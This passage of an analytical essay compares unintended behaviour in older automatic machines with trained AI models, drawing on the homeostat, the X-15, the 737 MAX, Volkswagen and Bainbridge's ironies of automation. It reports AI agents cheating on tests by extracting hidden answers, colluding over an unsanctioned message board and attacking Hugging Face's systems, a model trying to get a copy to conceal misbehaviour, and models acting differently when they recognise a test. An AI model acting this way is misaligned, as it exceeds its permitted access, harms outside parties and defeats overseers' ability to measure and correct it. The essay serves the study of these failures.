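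Four switches with 25 positions each allow 25 × 25 × 25 × 25 = 390,625 combinations, which agrees with Ashby's figure.

A simplified version with two units and invented numbers shows why some combinations work. Each magnet pulls itself towards the centre with a strength of 1. The first magnet pushes the second with strength b, and the second pushes the first with strength a. A displacement of 1 in the first magnet therefore comes back to it as a push of a × b. If a × b is less than 1, the pull towards the centre is stronger and the displacement dies away. If it is more than 1, the displacement grows.

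Suppose b is 2 and a is −1. The product is −2, so the magnets settle. The operator then reverses one connection, which changes b to −2, and the switch starts trying other values of a.

| Position of the switch | a | a × b | What the magnets do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | 2 | Run away |
| First change | −0.8 | 1.6 | Run away |
| Second change | −1.5 | 3 | Run away |
| Third change | 0.6 | −1.2 | Settle |

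Ashby recorded a similar run with two real units. After he reversed a connection, the switch changed three times before stability returned. The new setting again compensated for his change by reversing the action of one unit on the other.

Ashby trained the homeostat by punishment. He pushed the first magnet, and if the second moved the same way, he forced a third to an extreme position, which set the switches moving. The homeostat gave the forbidden response in the first two tests. In the third test, the second magnet moved the opposite way, so Ashby did not intervene, and the machine kept responding correctly. He had chosen the response he wanted and the rule for punishment, but not the settings that produced the response.

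In another test, he joined two magnets with a light glass fibre, a complication nobody had thought of until after the machine was built. The joined system became unstable, and the switches changed the settings until it stabilized. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again because its new settings depended on the fibre. Similarly, what the agents had learned, running to the end of the level, worked only while the coin stayed there.

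### What Ashby knew about his machine

Ashby wrote that this kind of adjustment might surprise a casual observer, but that we "can see that it is inevitable". His reason was that the machine keeps changing its settings until it reaches a stable combination. That explains why it becomes stable, but not which of the 390,625 combinations it will settle on.

Ashby compared the homeostat with an autopilot, which has to be connected correctly to the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that roll an aircraft. An ordinary autopilot connected in reverse keeps increasing every roll, but a homeostat would eventually change to a setting that levels the plane. Ashby said that such a pilot could "safely" be joined to the ailerons at random. This overstates the safety, because the plane would have to survive a steep roll before each change of setting.

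Ashby estimated that an ordinary system with a thousand variables needs at least a thousand correct settings to be stable, while one built like the homeostat needs only about six items of specification. The designer of a homeostat-like system has less to work out in advance but also knows less about the result. The same is true of modern AI training, on a much larger scale.

Stafford Beer, who applied cybernetics to management, wanted a controller that nobody had to design. According to Pickering's *The Science of the Unknowable* (2006), Beer hoped to give a factory an artificial brain that could adapt to changes in the business. He objected to assembling one from parts because "we have got to design the damn thing". He looked for natural systems to use instead and experimented with a whole pond ecosystem in a tank. He never found a useful way to connect such a system to a factory, but his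 attempts show that the idea is more than sixty years old.

In *Islands of Stability*, Pickering (2014) uses Ashby's homeostat to show the "uselessness of opening up black boxes". He argues that all there was to know about its units was that they would rearrange themselves at random under certain conditions, and that knowing this did not help the units reach a balance. In *Berkeley and Heiserman as an Unexhausted Architecture for Embodied Machine Intelligence*, Tucker (2026) reads Ashby almost the opposite way, as explaining how a machine could adapt without relying on "contemporary statistical black boxes". Pickering concedes in *Pickering's Cybernetics* that no cybernetician explicitly tells his story of unknowability.

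Pickering overstates how mysterious the homeostat was. Once it had settled, anyone could read the positions of its four switches and look up the corresponding values in Ashby's table. The tests devised by Routh and Hurwitz could also show, to a good approximation, whether a given combination was stable. Running the machine was the practical way to find a stable combination in 1948 because checking all 390,625 by hand would have been impractical, but a present-day computer could check them quickly.

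Random search becomes impractical in larger machines. Pickering reports that four fully connected units could settle within a couple of seconds, while a hundred would need far longer than the age of the universe. As a rough calculation, if each unit has an even chance of landing on a suitable setting and all of them must do so at once, four units need 2⁴ = 16 tries on average and a hundred need about 10³⁰. At ten tries a second, 10³⁰ tries would take about 4 × 10²¹ years. Since brains adapt within a lifetime, Ashby concluded that the parts of the brain and the world must be only sparsely connected.

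Gradient descent can adjust billions of connected parameters because it follows the slope of the loss instead of trying values at random. The homeostat is a precedent for a machine whose maker did not choose its final settings, but its settings were few enough to look up. Amodei's claim still holds for such machines if it means that nobody had built one whose learned settings were as hard to interpret as those of modern AI.

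### Sealed boxes and open ones

Critics of AI systems often call them black boxes, a term that Ashby took from electrical engineering. An engineer is given a sealed box and has to work out what is inside by applying any voltages they choose to its input terminals and observing its outputs. The problem sometimes arose with real equipment, such as when a secret, sealed bomb-sight became defective and somebody had to decide, without opening it, whether it was worth sending for repair.

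An engineer studying a sealed machine can learn about it only from the record of its inputs and outputs, which never fully determines what is inside. Ashby's example was a heavy wheel that turns in liquid and is driven through a spring. An engineer can adjust an electrical circuit to respond to every input exactly as the wheel does. If the middle of both machines is covered, no test of their inputs and outputs will show which one contains the wheel.

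Hidden changes of state are another difficulty. Suppose one box lights a lamp at every press of a button, while another does so for a thousand presses and then stops. A tester cannot tell them apart in the first thousand presses. Testers faced the same problem with the model that Betley and colleagues trained to write insecure code only after a trigger phrase. *Learning the Ashby Box* (Cretu, 2019) describes a simple controller built to deal with a small device of Ashby's that later writers treat as the standard black box.

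In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that trained networks are easier to examine and adjust than animals or people, because developers can read and change every parameter. A dog trainer can only watch what the dog does and reward or punish it, whereas a network's developers can record every number it computes and run a copy on the same input with one number changed. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* also stresses this complete access. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial reason to be hopeful, but it qualifies its optimism by saying that everything would be observable "if we just knew how to look".

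A person can have complete access to a mechanism and still be unable to say what it will do. Pickering's best example is a cellular automaton, a row of ones and zeros that a fixed rule keeps rewriting. Under the rule known as Rule 30, a cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1, and otherwise copies its left neighbour. A single 1 among zeros becomes 111, then 11001, then 1101111, and the pattern soon becomes very irregular. The rule is fully known, but Pickering says the only way to find out what a later row looks like is to keep applying it.

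Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point with a car's differential, the gears that let two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds in a corner. Someone who asks how a differential works wants to know about the gears, so a true answer about atoms is useless. They think knowledge of a model's parameters and of gradient descent is similarly too low-level to explain how the model works. They also argue that neuroscientists understand the brains of AI researchers better than those researchers understand their AIs, even though no neuroscientist can record every neuron.

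They offer no way of measuring that comparison, and they admit that neuroscience is older and has had far more funding. The comparison still weakens any argument that access alone brings understanding. Belrose and Pope have a stronger case about adjustment, because gradient descent can change every parameter without anyone understanding any of them, and no animal trainer has a comparable method. But gradient descent changes parameters only to improve a score, and CoinRun showed that improving a score doesn't determine what the model learns.

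### What researchers can read from a model

Optimists have sometimes claimed much more than access. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the British Parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. One of the firm's partners later acknowledged that the claim was untrue.

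Amodei writes that the conventional wisdom for decades was that models were inscrutable "black boxes", and that this has begun to change. The main effort is in mechanistic interpretability, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines as aiming to understand the computations behind a network's abilities. Much of this work examines activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes an input. Unlike the model's parameters, activations change from one input to the next.

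Researchers at the laboratory Transluce asked a small version of Meta's Llama model whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, and it wrongly chose 9.11. They had recorded which kinds of text most strongly raised each of the model's activations, and had trained another model to summarise the results as English labels. Some of the strongest activations during the wrong answer had labels connected with dates, the September 11 attacks or Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model gave the right answer.

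This is a counterexample to the strongest form of Pearl's complaint, because the researchers found a likely cause and removed it without retraining the model. The suppression matters more than the labels because an activation can accompany a mistake without contributing to it, but if suppressing it corrects the answer, it was probably part of the cause. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration, though he noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program. The labels are also much less complete than the meanings Deep Blue's builders could give. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the field has made between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the progress it needs.

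Later work has traced some longer computations. A researcher interviewed by O'Reilly said that models which produce one token at a time have often already determined words several tokens ahead, and that they represent general concepts internally. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how a version of Claude added 36 and 59. One set of activations approximated the answer while another computed its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the standard method of carrying the one, which did not match the computation they had observed.

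Some useful information about a model can be read without tracing its computation. A probe is in effect a small perceptron that takes a model's activations as its input. Nanda's team found that simple probes detected harmful requests better than more elaborate methods, with a reported accuracy of 99.9 per cent. Even so, if 100 requests in a million are harmful and the probe misclassifies one in a thousand of both harmful and harmless requests, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms while catching nearly all of the 100 harmful requests. A probe also detects only what its makers trained it to detect.

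Nanda once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. By the time he spoke to the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2025, he aimed only to read most of the concepts a model uses most of the time and rely on other methods for the rest. Researchers can now often detect that a model is processing a particular concept, follow parts of some computations, and test a suspected cause by changing activations. They cannot list everything a large model has learned or show from its parameters that it has no harmful aim. If they find no sign of one, they may have looked in the wrong place.

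Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it. When Palisade Research found models that resisted being shut down, Nanda's team examined one model's reasoning and concluded that it was confused about its instructions rather than trying to preserve itself. But written reasoning is another output of the model, and the addition example shows that a model's account of its own work can be wrong. Anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning therefore needs other evidence, such as its activations or a record of what it did.

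## How automatic machines and trained models do what nobody intended

A record of what a machine did can show that something went wrong without showing why. If a room is cold, the boiler may have failed, the heating may be swinging between too much and too little, or a lamp may be warming the thermostat's sensor. A new boiler will not help if the lamp is the cause. The table lists five causes of unintended behaviour and a repair for each.

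| Cause | What goes wrong | A repair that acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Broken part | A component no longer does what its maker specified | Mend or replace the component |
| Unstable loop | Each correction leaves a larger error than the last | Make smaller corrections, or use fresher measurements |
| Conditions the design did not allow for | The system follows its usual rule where that rule gives a bad result | Change the rule or the training |
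| Exploited measure | The system raises its score without doing what the score stands for | Change the measure, or check the work in another way |
| Behaviour that changes under test | Test results do not represent ordinary use | Disguise the test, or measure in ordinary use |

One accident can involve several of these causes in succession, so a comparison has to say which of them it concerns.

### When a part breaks

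Of the reasons earlier machines did what nobody intended, a broken part is the easiest to apply to trained models, because they run on ordinary hardware and software. In August 2025, Anthropic's model Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company traced this to a faulty server configuration that caused errors in choosing tokens. Training had not changed the model. Engineers undid the configuration change, much as a mechanic would replace a bad valve.

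A valve is faulty if it departs from its design drawing. A trained model's parameters can't be faulty in quite the same way, because nobody specified what each one should do. Engineers can check that a copy of the model matches the saved original, and if it does, no part has failed, however badly the model behaves.

### The X-15 and its rising gain

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew to the edge of space between 1959 and 1968. A bomber dropped it at about 45,000 feet, it climbed under its own power, and it glided down to land about 12 minutes later. The density of the air changed so much along the way that a small movement of the tail turned the plane sharply low down but had almost no effect near the top, where small rockets turned it instead.

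This makes it hard to choose a gain, or strength of correction. A gain high enough for thin air is too high for thick air. Two of the three X-15s let the pilot select the gain. The third had a system that adjusted its own, which NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes in detail:

1. The pilot moves the stick, which sets a wanted rate of turn.
2. The system subtracts the measured rate from the wanted rate, multiplies the difference by the gain and moves the tail accordingly.
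3. It raises the gain until the controls begin to tremble slightly, a sign that the loop is close to instability.
4. It measures the size of the tremble, lowers the gain if the tremble exceeds a preset level, and raises the gain again if the tremble dies away.

The designers did not need accurate figures for the plane's aerodynamics, and the system did not need to measure the air around the plane. The system flew 65 times, and NASA considered the plane that carried it better than the other two for flights out of the atmosphere.

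The danger came on the way down. In the earlier room example, a controller with readings one step old was stable only if k, the size of its correction relative to the measured error, stayed below 1. For an aircraft, k depends on the gain multiplied by the effectiveness of the tail. These invented numbers use the same limit:

| Situation | Effectiveness of the tail | Gain | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin air | 0.02 | 40 | 0.8 |
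| Thicker air, gain lowered in time | 0.10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Thicker air, gain still at its maximum | 0.10 | 40 | 4.0 |

NASA found two ways the gain could stay too high. First, slack in the mechanical controls kept small movements from passing through the loop, so the gain could remain at its maximum during a descent while the air thickened. Second, a large command from the pilot could saturate the electrical signal, holding it at its upper limit, where it could not show a tremble. Measuring no tremble, the part of the system that adjusted the gain raised it further. Once the loop became unstable, the controls swung at their greatest speed and the oscillation kept itself going. Because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, an oscillation in pitch could leave the pilot unable to control roll.

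On two flights this briefly made the plane uncontrollable in roll. On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took it to 266,000 feet, according to NASA's *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV*. Barshi, Statler and Orr give a timeline of the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, an electric motor in a wingtip experiment began to arc, which disturbed the plane's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The plane drifted off its heading and went into a spin. It came out after three turns, upside down and diving. Seven seconds later the self-adjusting system began to oscillate, driving the tail back and forth at 26 degrees a second. After another 17 seconds the plane began to break up, and Adams was killed.

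The accident began with a faulty piece of equipment and ended with an unstable loop. Barshi and colleagues fault the programme's managers for not requiring experimental equipment to be tested in flight conditions before installation. But they attribute the plane's destruction to the loads from the oscillation, and think Adams could probably have prevented it by switching the system off. They say the system's tendency to oscillate near maximum gain was already known.

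Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, focus on the controller's design. They simulated the flight with one control surface losing 80 per cent of its effectiveness, and a newer kind of adaptive controller recovered where the original had failed. They conclude that every X-15 flight would have been safe with modern controllers. That conclusion is too strong, because the 80 per cent loss was their assumption about what the electrical fault did, and they reconstructed the flight from radio transcripts. With the original controller, their simulated plane also never recovered from its spin, although the real one did. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, work from reconstructed flight data and consider electrical, instrument and control failures together.

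In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call this accident the only one in aerospace in which the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control died. This is weak evidence of how risky such control is, because few crewed vehicles of the time had it.

In trained models, the corresponding failure occurs during training. Google's 2022 report on PaLM, a large language model, describes about 20 sudden jumps in the loss during training of the largest version. Each time, the engineers restarted from a copy of the model saved about 100 steps before the jump and skipped a few hundred batches of data. When they tried the skipped batches on a copy saved at another point, the loss did not jump. The jumps came from the combination of particular data and the model's parameters at that moment, much as a gain of 40 is ruinous only in thicker air.

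The causes match well, since in both cases a correction that was safe in one state of the system was too large in another. The problem is easier to fix in training because engineers can go back to a saved copy, which a pilot cannot do.

### The 737 MAX and a false reading

The Boeing 737 MAX had a control system called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. According to Fortune (2020), it was meant to make the plane feel the same to pilots as the previous generation of 737s. MCAS relied on a sensor that measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stops producing enough lift. When the reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to lower the nose.

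On 29 October 2018, that sensor was off by 21 degrees on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta, according to AVweb's *Lion Air*. A workshop had miscalibrated the sensor while refurbishing it, and the airline's mechanics missed the fault, according to the Indonesian report described in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The plane dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both crashes, bad data from a single sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots could no longer recover, as WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* explains.

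MCAS did not stop because the sensor's error was so large. Suppose it acts whenever the sensor reads more than 15 degrees (an invented threshold). If the true angle is 5 degrees and the error is 21, the sensor reads 26. Lowering the nose reduces the reading, but the reading reaches 15 only when the true angle is minus 6. The system therefore steers towards an angle that nobody wants, just as the thermostat with a lamp beside it steers towards the wrong temperature, but the thermostat's owner had much more time than the pilots to find the cause.

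MCAS responded to the broken sensor's reading as its designers had specified, but assumptions about the conditions in which it would work were wrong. AirlineRatings quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that reliance on one sensor "met all certification requirements". Boeing had followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, and it had classed an unwanted activation as a "major" hazard instead of a "hazardous" or "catastrophic" one. Because of this lower rating, Boeing did not use a simulator to test either the full 2.5 degrees of tail movement that MCAS could command at low speed or several mistaken activations in a row.

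There were warnings of the danger. Fortune reports from the US House of Representatives' investigation that a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a mistaken activation of MCAS in 2012, and concluded that it could be catastrophic. The crew of the Lion Air plane's previous flight had the same fault and dealt with it by switching off the powered tail adjustment. According to AVweb, they did not report the fault after landing, so the next crew did not hear of it. The flight manuals contained nothing about MCAS, according to slides from the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF (2020).

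A trained model can also apply its usual rule where the rule no longer fits, as the CoinRun agents did when they ran past the coin to the end of the level. The agents had not malfunctioned either. But engineers had written the rule for MCAS, so anyone with the design could list its inputs and ask what would happen if each one were wrong. The CoinRun agents learned to run to the end without anyone writing that rule, and the researchers discovered it only when they moved the coin.

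The causes are therefore only partly the same. Checking each input is as useful for an AI agent as for an aircraft, since an agent can receive a false file or error message, but it does not reveal which rule the agent learned to apply to those inputs.

### Scoring well without doing the work

MCAS acted on a wrong sensor reading but could not have caused the error. Exploiting a measure requires a process that tries different behaviours and keeps whatever scores best. Alignment researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where a system scores well on the stated measure in a way that defeats its purpose.

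The problem is older than modern AI. Samuel had to close a loophole of this kind in his checkers program. In 1994 the computer artist Karl Sims had a program generate simulated creatures, alter them at random and keep the fastest. He hoped for creatures that walked. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) recounts how some evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over instead of walking, which gave them a good speed over the short time he measured. Sims had to let each creature settle on the ground before he started measuring.

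METR tests AI models on more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. It then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, called its 50% time horizon. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

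The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

A simplified example shows how a few long tasks can make such a difference. Suppose a model completes 70 per cent of four-hour tasks honestly. On sixteen-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly in 40 per cent of attempts, cheats in 20 per cent and fails in 40 per cent. Assume also that the success rate falls by the same number of percentage points each time the task length quadruples.

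If cheating counts as failure, the success rate drops from 70 per cent on four-hour tasks to 40 per cent on 16-hour tasks, passing 50 per cent at about 10 hours. Leaving out the cheating attempts, the model succeeds in 40 of the remaining 80 attempts at 16-hour tasks, so its horizon is 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate drops only from 70 to 60 per cent, and a straight-line extrapolation reaches 50 per cent at 64 hours, far longer than any task in the example.

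METR does not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It also says that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate is not a fixed property of the model. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Sims's creatures and GPT-5.6 Sol both gained points without doing the intended work, so fixing the measure makes sense for both. But Sims had no way to tell his creatures that falling over was forbidden, whereas METR's definition of cheating includes strategies that the task's instructions ruled out. In those cases the instructions already prohibited the strategies but the measure didn't account for this, so rewriting the instructions more carefully would not address the whole problem.

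### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

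OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, which asks each agent to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. The company launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. The test's makers had accidentally included some impossible tasks, in which the weakness could not be exploited in the required way. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and in doing so found a way to communicate.

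About 1,200 agents eventually used the unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent soon took part, though some may have done so only briefly. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the activity was unethical and outside their tasks, and said they took part to help the others. One agent judged the activity malicious and declined to take part.

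The agents were apparently trying to get a passing score on tasks that had no honest solution. They had worked out the hidden strings within hours, but in their reasoning they assumed, based on a published paper about the test, that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR thinks they attacked mainly to get details of the scorer, more than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, and as far as METR could tell, an agent could have passed by submitting the string it already had.

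Like MCAS, the agents acted on false information. MCAS had one response to a high reading, and engineers had chosen it years before the crash. The agents responded to a mistaken assumption by dividing up research, assigning work to one another and attacking an outside company. Nobody had chosen those responses, and engineers had no list they could have checked beforehand to see what an agent would do if it was wrong about the scorer.

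Reward hacking doesn't explain everything about the incident either. Some agents ran experiments to get information for the others, even though doing so was likely to spoil their own tasks. An agent pursuing only its own score would have no reason to do that unless it no longer expected to pass. METR describes a general inclination to help "peers", but the investigation didn't cover how training produced it.

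METR's figures for joining apply only to agents that had found the board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were 6 per cent of them. The investigators also had so much material that they had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, which METR calls often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where marked.

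### Volkswagen's cars and models that recognise a test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. In a laboratory test a car drives on rollers, so its wheels turn while its steering wheel stays still. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emission controls fully. On the road it reduced them, and the agency said the cars then emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

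People wrote that response on purpose. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017. According to the agreed statement of facts, engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained exhaust parts, so they improved the software's ability to recognise a test. Investigators could find both the rule in the code and people who had discussed it.

A trained model may also behave differently in a test, although no programmer wrote a rule telling it to. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is probably being tested "evaluation awareness". Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI examined it in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They measured covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the user or secretly breaking a rule, then trained the models to reason about written principles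 against such behaviour. Covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent of cases in OpenAI's o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in its o4-mini.

This apparent thirtyfold improvement may overstate the real one, because the models often remarked in their reasoning that they might be under test. Apollo and OpenAI found evidence that recognising a test itself reduced covert actions and that failing to recognise one increased them. Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of tests and never misbehaves in them, but misbehaves in 2 per cent of the tests it takes for real work. The measured rate is then 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 per cent. In ordinary use, where it takes every case for real work, the rate would be 2 per cent, five times as high. These figures are invented and the true gap may be much smaller, but its size cannot be worked out from the test result alone.

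Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from September 2025, describes another approach to the problem. Researchers suppressed internal activity connected with recognising tests, and the model misbehaved more in some of the tests. This method depends on finding the right activity, whereas inspectors could check a Volkswagen by driving it on a road with measuring equipment in the boot.

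By June 2026 the evidence had become harder to interpret. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning a good deal about its test environment, and OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so visible, because monitoring that catches cheating would probably also catch worse behaviour. It would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less often in tests, since that model might have learned to avoid detection rather than to behave well. METR says that telling these two explanations apart requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

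A test can exaggerate a model's misbehaviour as well as hide it, so the Volkswagen comparison is also too simple in suggesting that a system behaves well under inspection and badly elsewhere. The Hugging Face agents had plenty of information that they were in a test, and it made their behaviour worse because they were trying to pass. In the cases METR saw, agents that planned to alter their own records reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, not the people who might read the records later.

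Volkswagen's software and a model that recognises when it is being tested both make an inspector's measurements unrepresentative of ordinary use, but the causes differ. Engineers wrote Volkswagen's rule for detecting tests, so a court could punish them and a software update could remove the rule. With a trained model, developers first have to establish whether it behaves differently during tests, then find which part of the training encouraged this. Further training on the same tests might only make the model better at telling them apart from real work.

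### Do only trained models find new strategies?

Older automatic machines do not always carry out their makers' plans, although MCAS and the Volkswagen software did. The difference between old and new machines is therefore not simply that an automatic machine carries out its maker's plan while a trained model can invent its own.

In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, two researchers at the University of Sussex, had a program search for an electronic circuit that would produce a regular oscillation. The program built each candidate in real hardware and kept those with the best output. One successful circuit worked as a radio receiver, amplifying signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own oscillation. Nothing in the experiment resembled a language model, but the search still found a solution that relied on equipment no one had listed among the circuit's resources.

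Bird and Layzell's radio, a circuit that could exploit whatever was near the bench, shows that a search can produce a strategy its builders never considered if they reward results and leave the method open. A language model has a wider range of strategies within reach because its training text contains a great deal about computers, organisations and rules. An agent can combine these in one task without a long trial of random changes. The agents could read about their own test and adjust their plans within hours.

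A sceptic may reply that many of the alarming cases result from bad specifications and badly designed tests. This reply has considerable support. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, failed to isolate them and rewarded a result they could not honestly achieve. METR's remarks about prompts suggest that clearer wording might reduce cheating. A company that set its staff impossible targets and paid them for each one they met would also expect some cheating.

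The agents could not succeed honestly because the task was impossible, but that does not explain what they did next. An older program given an impossible task would usually have run out of time or reported an error. The agents could also have reported the problem, and at least one declined to join the attack. METR notes that, by OpenAI's own account, agents had also been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

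Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by giving the same model possible and impossible tasks, with and without an explicit ban on contacting outside systems, and comparing how often it breaks the rules. If it broke them only when the task was impossible, the sceptic would be mostly right. The problem would still matter in practice, because people often give AI agents impossible tasks by accident, for example by asking for a program that satisfies two contradictory requirements.

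## People who supervise automation

When an automatic machine does something nobody intended, its designers often expect a person to step in. Boeing, for example, relied on pilots to respond quickly if MCAS activated by mistake. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people often cannot do what such designers expect of them. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft.

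### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and wants to remove them. The designer automates what they can, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator usually also has to watch the automation and take over if it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators overcorrect and make the output swing around the target. Physical skills decline without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching an automated plant may be no more skilled than a beginner. Operators also tend to have to take over when something is wrong with the process, which demands more skill than usual.

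Knowledge fades in a similar way. People remember best what they use often, and operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

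Watching an automatic system is also hard. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display where very little happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working.

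Bainbridge's most serious objection is that the operator who checks a computer's decisions has been given "an impossible task". A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, then asks a person to make sure that it makes them properly. The operator cannot follow the calculations in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company automated the decisions because human judgement was inadequate, the operator has no good basis for judging the results either.

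Better automation makes it harder for operators to take over when it fails, because they get less practice as failures become rarer. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training. She suggested simulators, a short period of manual control in each shift, and automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

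### An experiment on complacency

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured how well people notice when an automatic monitor fails. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

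For some participants, the routine caught a constant percentage of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the percentage alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people with the changing one.

When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently under either routine. They could evidently see the failures, but seem to have stopped looking when they had other work and the automation behaved steadily. This supports Bainbridge's claim that operators do not properly monitor automation that has worked acceptably for a long time. It is weaker evidence for her half-hour limit, because the routine had to fail often enough to measure in a short session, whereas the operator of a reliable plant may wait months for a failure.

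### Mode confusion

Even attentive operators can misjudge what the automation is doing. Many autopilots have several modes, and the same control can have different effects in each. Mode confusion occurs when an operator acts as if the automation were in one mode while it is in another.

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 hit a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. On this aircraft, one knob set either the angle or the speed of descent, depending on the mode. A crew that wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees could instead command a descent of 3,300 feet a minute, which the display showed as 33. At 150 knots, an aircraft descending at 3.3 degrees loses about 880 feet a minute, so the mistake would make it descend nearly four times as fast as intended. The French investigators could not be certain what the crew had done, but they listed mode confusion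 as one of the probable explanations.

The A320's autopilot could follow such a command without malfunctioning. A user can make the same mistake with a coding agent that can either propose changes or carry them out, by believing it is only proposing changes when it is carrying them out.

### Endsley's ironies of AI

Mica Endsley, who studies how people keep track of complex systems, applied Bainbridge's argument to AI in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023). She cites a count of 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious difficulty understanding what the automation was doing. She argues that producing automatic behaviour in a new way does not remove such problems, because they come from the change in people's role. In what she calls the automation conundrum, the more automation a system has and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators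 are to notice critical information and take over successfully.

She adds five ironies specific to AI. The first, that AI is still not very intelligent, has dated most. The others don't depend on it:

- The more adaptive an AI system is, the harder it is to understand, and a user's picture of it may be out of date after each change.
- More capable AI makes people worse at compensating for its faults, because they often don't realise that they have lost track of the situation.
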